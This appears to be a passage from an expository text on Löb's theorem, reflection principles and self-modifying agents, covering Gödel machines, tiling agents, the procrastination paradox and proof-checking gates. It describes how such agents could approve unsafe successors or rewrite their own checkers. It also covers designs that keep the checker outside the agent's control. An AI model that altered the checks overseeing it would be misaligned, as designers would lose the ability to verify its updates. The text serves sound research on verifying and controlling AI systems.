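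Suppose an agent proposes the downward rule for the number system and proves that every theorem is even. The proof is correct but doesn't establish the judge's claim, which covers every list of axioms and fails for the list containing 5. The judge can refuse the rule, or accept it while 0 is the only axiom and have the checker turn it off as soon as anyone adds another.

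## Can a reasoner justify its own new rules?

An agent might defend a new rule by arguing that its current system proves the rule is safe and that everything the system proves is true. Two theorems of logic limit how far the system itself can support this argument. They apply to any formal system S whose axioms a program can list and that includes enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931), S cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem (1955), S proves P whenever it proves "if P is provable in S, then P".

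Logicians abbreviate "P is provable in S" as □P. A reflection principle for S is an assertion that whatever S proves is true. S has no single formula for "true", so the principle is stated as many axioms, one implication □P → P for each sentence P. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this implication only for sentences P that it already proves, even though the implication means only that if S proves P, then P is true.

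### Löb's proof

The proof uses three facts about provability:

- **(a)** If S proves P, then S also proves □P, because it can verify the finished proof line by line.
- **(b)** S proves that if □(P → Q) and □P hold, then so does □Q, because one more step joins the two proofs.
- **(c)** S proves □P → □□P, which is fact (a) stated inside S.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any P, Gödel's methods produce a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → P. L means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now suppose S proves □P → P.

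1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by facts (a) and (b).
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by fact (b).
4. □L → □□L, by fact (c).
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the supposition.
7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6.
8. □L, from line 7 by fact (a).
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is False. The implication □False → False means that S does not prove a contradiction, so if S proves its own consistency, it also proves False.

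If a formal system S could prove □P → P ("if S proves P, then P") for every statement P, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every P. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own reliability in this way.

### Why Milawa can replace its checker

Milawa, described in the previous section, accepts a new checker only after a proof that the old one can prove every theorem the new one can. This claim has the form □new P → □old P, whereas a claim that the new checker proves only true statements would have the form □new P → P.

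If the "new" checker is an exact copy of the old one, the first claim becomes □P → □P, which is trivial. The second becomes □P → P, which by Löb's theorem is provable only if P is already a theorem. Milawa's claim compares what two checkers can prove and doesn't infer that a statement is true because it is provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't block it.

A rule and an implication differ in a similar way. Consider the rule "from □P, infer P". If S proves □P only when P has a proof, this rule is admissible, since it yields only sentences that S already proves. The implication □P → P is stronger because one can use it when □P is only an assumption. Löb's proof does this in line 6, where it assumes □L, obtains □P, and then infers P without having proved □P outright.

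### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes his design for a program that may rewrite any of its own code, including the part that checks proofs. The program starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for code that would rewrite the program, along with a proof that running that code now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds both, the program runs the code.

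If the program is left as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. A proof therefore has to show that making the rewrite now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber calls every such rewrite globally optimal. This might be easy to prove without calculating the exact utility of either choice, for example when a rewrite doubles the speed of a subroutine and takes only a moment to make.

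The machine uses its initial axioms without proving them. They describe its hardware, its starting code, the rewards and costs, the possible environments and the utility function, and they include standard mathematics and probability theory. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that these axioms are consistent. But even if they are consistent, an axiom that describes the hardware incorrectly could let the machine find a valid proof that a harmful rewrite is useful.

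Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that this excludes far more than exotic cases:

1. The machine has to compare each rewrite with remaining unchanged, and an unchanged machine will go on trusting its axioms.
2. It can't prove that those axioms are consistent.
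3. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could find a "proof" in favour of any rewrite, and might happen to pick the best one possible.
4. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite in front of it is strictly better than remaining unchanged.

By this argument, even the faster subroutine might be impossible to justify. Schmidhuber's theorem is still correct, but it guarantees only that a rewrite is optimal if the machine finds the required proof, and few such proofs may exist.

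The more recent paper *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that any gate of this kind misses improvements. It uses a simple score: a program gets 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Confirming that the old program scores 0 can require knowing that it runs forever, and no program can list all the programs that do. But a program can list every update that a proof-checking gate accepts. The gate therefore misses infinitely many real improvements, even if it accepts nothing else.

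Replacing proofs with some other automatic test doesn't remove the problem. For any test that always reaches a decision, one can write a candidate program that runs the test on its own code, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. If a program's score is its output and the current program scores 0, the test either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is. This is a worst case, and a test can still be useful for the updates that people actually propose.

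### Successors with weaker and weaker rules

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that build their own successors. The announcement *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that they called these agents "tiling" because each approves the construction of a very similar agent, which creates a repeating pattern. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that Löb's theorem prevents the most straightforward version from working, a difficulty now known as the Löbian obstacle.

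Fallenstein and Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), give a clear model in which an agent has a safe fallback action. An untrusted component may suggest another action, along with a proof in a system T that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Anyone who believes the theorems of T can conclude that this agent does at least as well as its fallback.

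Suppose the suggested action is to build a successor of the same design that checks proofs in a system T′. The agent now needs to reach the same conclusion inside T:

1. The successor's code shows that it will either take its fallback action or have a proof in T′ that its chosen action is at least as good.
2. Whatever T′ proves about such comparisons is true.
3. The successor therefore does at least as well as its fallback.

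The agent can't know which proofs the successor will find, so step 2 has to cover all of them, which makes it a reflection principle for T′. If T′ is the same system as T, Löb's theorem applies, and T would prove that every action, however bad, is at least as good as the fallback.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a simple way round this. Let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus a reflection principle for Tₙ. An agent that uses T₇ can then approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T₀, and the agent that uses it can't approve a successor this way. All the systems are consistent if set theory with an inaccessible cardinal is, but every successor can prove less than its builder, and the designer has to choose the number of rewrites at the start.

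Fallenstein and Soares use their procrastination paradox to show how an agent can go wrong by trusting a successor with the same rules. The agent wants someone to press a button at some point, and doesn't care when. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its unchanged future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. The agent repeats this reasoning at every step and never presses the button. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the argument, so it presses the button at once.

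Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each system proves only true theorems and proves a reflection principle for the next, so an agent can justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein achieved this by restricting the principle to statements that a checkable property, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world", holds for every t. This excludes statements such as "someone will eventually press the button".

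A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, proposes a comparison like Milawa's. Agent X accepts a successor Y if ordinary arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can then accept an exact copy of itself, because the claim is trivial. To show that X is safe, start with the fact that X can't lose in one step, by construction. Y therefore can't either, so X can't lose in two steps, and so on. This relies on arithmetic proving only true statements, but the people who build X assume that, so X doesn't have to prove it. The method shares a limit with Fallenstein's sequence, since an agent that puts off the button forever never loses at any particular step.

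### Turing's and Feferman's progressions

The systems T₀ to T₇ follow an idea Alan Turing proposed in 1939, which is to start with a trusted system and strengthen it by repeatedly adding reflection principles. If stage 0 is Peano arithmetic, stage 1 adds a reflection principle for stage 0, stage 2 adds one for stage 1, and so on. Stage ω, the first infinite stage, combines all the finite ones, and stage ω + 1 adds a reflection principle for stage ω.

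Turing proved that this reaches every true statement of the form "every number has property F", provided a program can test F for each number. Goldbach's conjecture has this form. But *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) quotes Turing's own comment: "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value." The proof shows why. Stage ω has infinitely many axioms, so one needs a program to list them, and that program can contain a trick:

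1. The program lists the axioms of stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and tests the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on for property F as it goes. If it ever finds a number without F, it adds the axiom "the system whose axioms I list is consistent".
2. If some number lacks F, this system proves its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second theorem, is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can prove this connection.
3. The next stage asserts that the system is consistent. It follows that every number has F.

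If every number has F, the program never adds the extra axiom and lists exactly the axioms of the ordinary stage ω. But knowing this requires knowing that every number has F. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger explain in *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) that such definitions disguise the statement one wants to prove. The trick also "proves" the statement if it is false, because the system is then inconsistent and the next stage proves everything. A judge who lets an agent describe the stages in its own way is therefore, in effect, letting it choose its axioms.

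Turing had hoped that the progression would reach every true statement of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that it doesn't, but that a progression using a stronger reflection principle does. Turing's principle has a separate axiom for each sentence, while Feferman's, called uniform reflection, has one for each formula φ, stating that for every number n, if S proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. This helps when S can prove that each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on has a proof, but can't prove "φ(n) for every n".

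Feferman's result also depends on choosing a suitable description of the stages. Pakhomov and colleagues calculate how many stages are needed to prove a statement, which depends on how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate in it. With natural descriptions, the number of stages is a useful measure of how strong a theory is. According to *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024), Turing suggested restricting the method to carefully selected descriptions but didn't develop the idea. With this restriction, the method is no longer guaranteed to reach every truth.

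### Paying for reflection with large cardinals

Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar put reflection into a working proof assistant, HOL4. As Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, explain, their software proves statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" in four steps:

1. It represents the formulas and proofs of higher-order logic as data inside HOL4. This gives two copies of the logic, an inner one that HOL4 reasons about and an outer one that it reasons in.
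2. Earlier work had proved in HOL4 that whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of it.
3. The software assumes that some type is as large as an inaccessible cardinal. It uses this type to build a model in which the symbols of φ mean the same as they do in the outer logic.
4. If the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true in this model and therefore in the outer logic.

Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because the outer copy of the logic assumes a large cardinal and the inner copy doesn't. For the same reason, the argument can't simply be repeated. Someone who assumes n + 1 inaccessible cardinals can trust proofs that assume n of them, so the assumptions again form a descending chain.

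Fallenstein and Kumar remove the fixed limit with a technique called model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the code that decides on replacements. Safe(t, v) means that version v, and every later version it permits, behaves safely for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof that, for every t, Safe(t, v) holds if there are t nested large cardinals.

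If there are t + 1 such cardinals, the reflection principle shows that any version the system installs is safe for t updates. The original version is therefore safe for t + 1 updates, provided it behaves well until the first replacement. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so every version can use the same argument about its successor.

In return, one has to assume that nested sequences of these cardinals exist for every finite length. Set theorists can justify this by assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists, which is a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar automated the reflection principles but left building a self-modifying system for later. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that the implementation ran into difficulties that earlier theory had not revealed, mainly because HOL lets one theorem apply to many types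 at once.

### Bounded proofs and probabilities

Real agents can check only proofs up to some length, which helps a little. For any fixed number k, a consistent system S can prove that it has no proof of False with at most k symbols. The proof checks every text up to that length, so it may be enormous.

But Löb's theorem has a bounded version, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states for a formula φ(k) about a number k. Suppose S proves, for all sufficiently large k, that φ(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then φ(k) has such a proof for all sufficiently large k. So an agent that limits the length of its proofs still can't, in general, endorse all its own short proofs.

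The bounded theorem can also show that two copies of a program will cooperate. Each copy cooperates if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the other will cooperate. If such a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem's condition holds. The theorem then implies that the proof exists for large enough k, so both copies cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how large k must be as an open problem, so nobody can yet use this result to set a practical limit on proof length.

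Limiting the test instead of the proof has a different cost. Moser and colleagues show that a gate can reliably find improvements if it runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers a fixed number of candidates. What it finds, though, are improvements in the timed score. Take four tasks and a program that solves them all, but too slowly for the timer:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Failed | Timed score | True score |
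|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| First update | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Second update | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The gate correctly accepts both updates, but the program gets worse each time. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation now and then with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

Other approaches give up proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox affects this system in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to tiling, using agents that maximize expected utility. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason in probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties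 over time. Because these agents don't need a proof that a successor is safe, they have none to offer anyone else. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

One can also block a step in Löb's proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents that don't always know whether they know something. Fact (c) then fails for their knowledge, so line 4 of the proof fails too. This describes people reasonably well, but it doesn't help an agent that relies on formal proof in a system like S, because fact (c) is a theorem about provability in such a system and the agent can't choose to drop it.

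### Does accepting a theory commit you to its consistency?

Nobody can prove the consistency of Peano arithmetic within Peano arithmetic, but it would be odd to accept all its theorems and doubt that they are consistent. Feferman held that accepting a theory brings implicit commitments that go beyond its theorems. Philosophers disagree about this, and the answer affects whether someone who accepts a system has reason to accept a reflection principle for it.

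Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, defend the thesis with an argument that starts from the fact that, for any particular text y, S proves "if y is a proof of φ, then φ". If y is a proof of φ, S can repeat it to obtain φ, and if it isn't, S can verify that. S can therefore prove the conditional for each y separately, but by Löb's theorem it can't in general prove a single statement covering every y.

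Łełyk and Nicolai close this gap with two principles about commitment. Both refer to a very weak theory of arithmetic, which serves as common ground.

- **Invariance.** Suppose a fast procedure turns every proof in one system into a proof of the same statement in another, and the weak theory can prove this. Then accepting the second system brings all the commitments of accepting the first.
- **Generalisation** (their name for it is Reflection). If the weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a system, then accepting the system commits one to "φ(n) for every n".

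The argument then has three steps:

1. Add to S, as axioms, all statements of the form "if y is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". S already proves each of them, so a fast procedure can turn any proof in the enlarged system into a proof in S.
2. By generalisation, accepting the enlarged system commits one to the claim that for every y and n, if y is a proof of φ(n), then φ(n). This is uniform reflection for φ.
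3. By invariance, accepting S already brings this commitment.

Neither principle alone leads to this result. Invariance holds if one's commitments are just the system's theorems. Generalisation adds no theorems in the original language to systems like Peano arithmetic, whose axioms follow fixed patterns. An opponent can therefore keep either principle and reject the other.

The philosopher Walter Dean has challenged the thesis, arguing that someone's reasons for accepting a theory may not extend to its consistency. For example, a finitist, who accepts only reasoning about finite objects, may be able to justify each theorem of a weak system separately without having a justification that covers them all at once, and would then reject generalisation.

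The thesis is most convincing for people who accept a theory because they believe its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, since that belief already implies that the theorems are true. It is less convincing for someone who uses a theory only because it has worked so far. In both cases, the reason for accepting the reflection principle comes from outside the theory. A judge who believes that Lean's rules prove only true statements has good reason to permit a reflection principle for them, but an agent can't derive the principle from those rules. Once the judge permits it, the same question arises for the enlarged system, as in Turing's progression.

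### Leaving the checker outside the reasoner

An agent avoids most of these difficulties if it can't change the checker. Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simpler version of their operating system, which installs an update only if there is a proof that the update behaves safely until the next replacement, and a comparison of the code shows that the replacement mechanism, including its proof checker, is unchanged or removed. The designers have to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that its logic proves only true statements, and the updated system never has to prove this itself.

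If an update may also change the checker, the designers need a reflection principle that works again for each new version. This is why Fallenstein and Kumar needed the nested cardinals. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion about successors. The problem is much easier if the successor may only think and not act, which the designers could arrange by limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

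An AI system that submits Lean proofs to a judge is in the easier position. It can use any private rules to find a proof, even unsound ones, because a correct checker will reject any invalid proofs that result. Nobody has to decide whether the system is right to trust itself. The judge still has to trust the permitted rules, and even the verified kernels described earlier assume that a set theory is consistent. The system also can't establish a theorem that needs a reflection principle for Lean's own rules unless the judge permits that principle.
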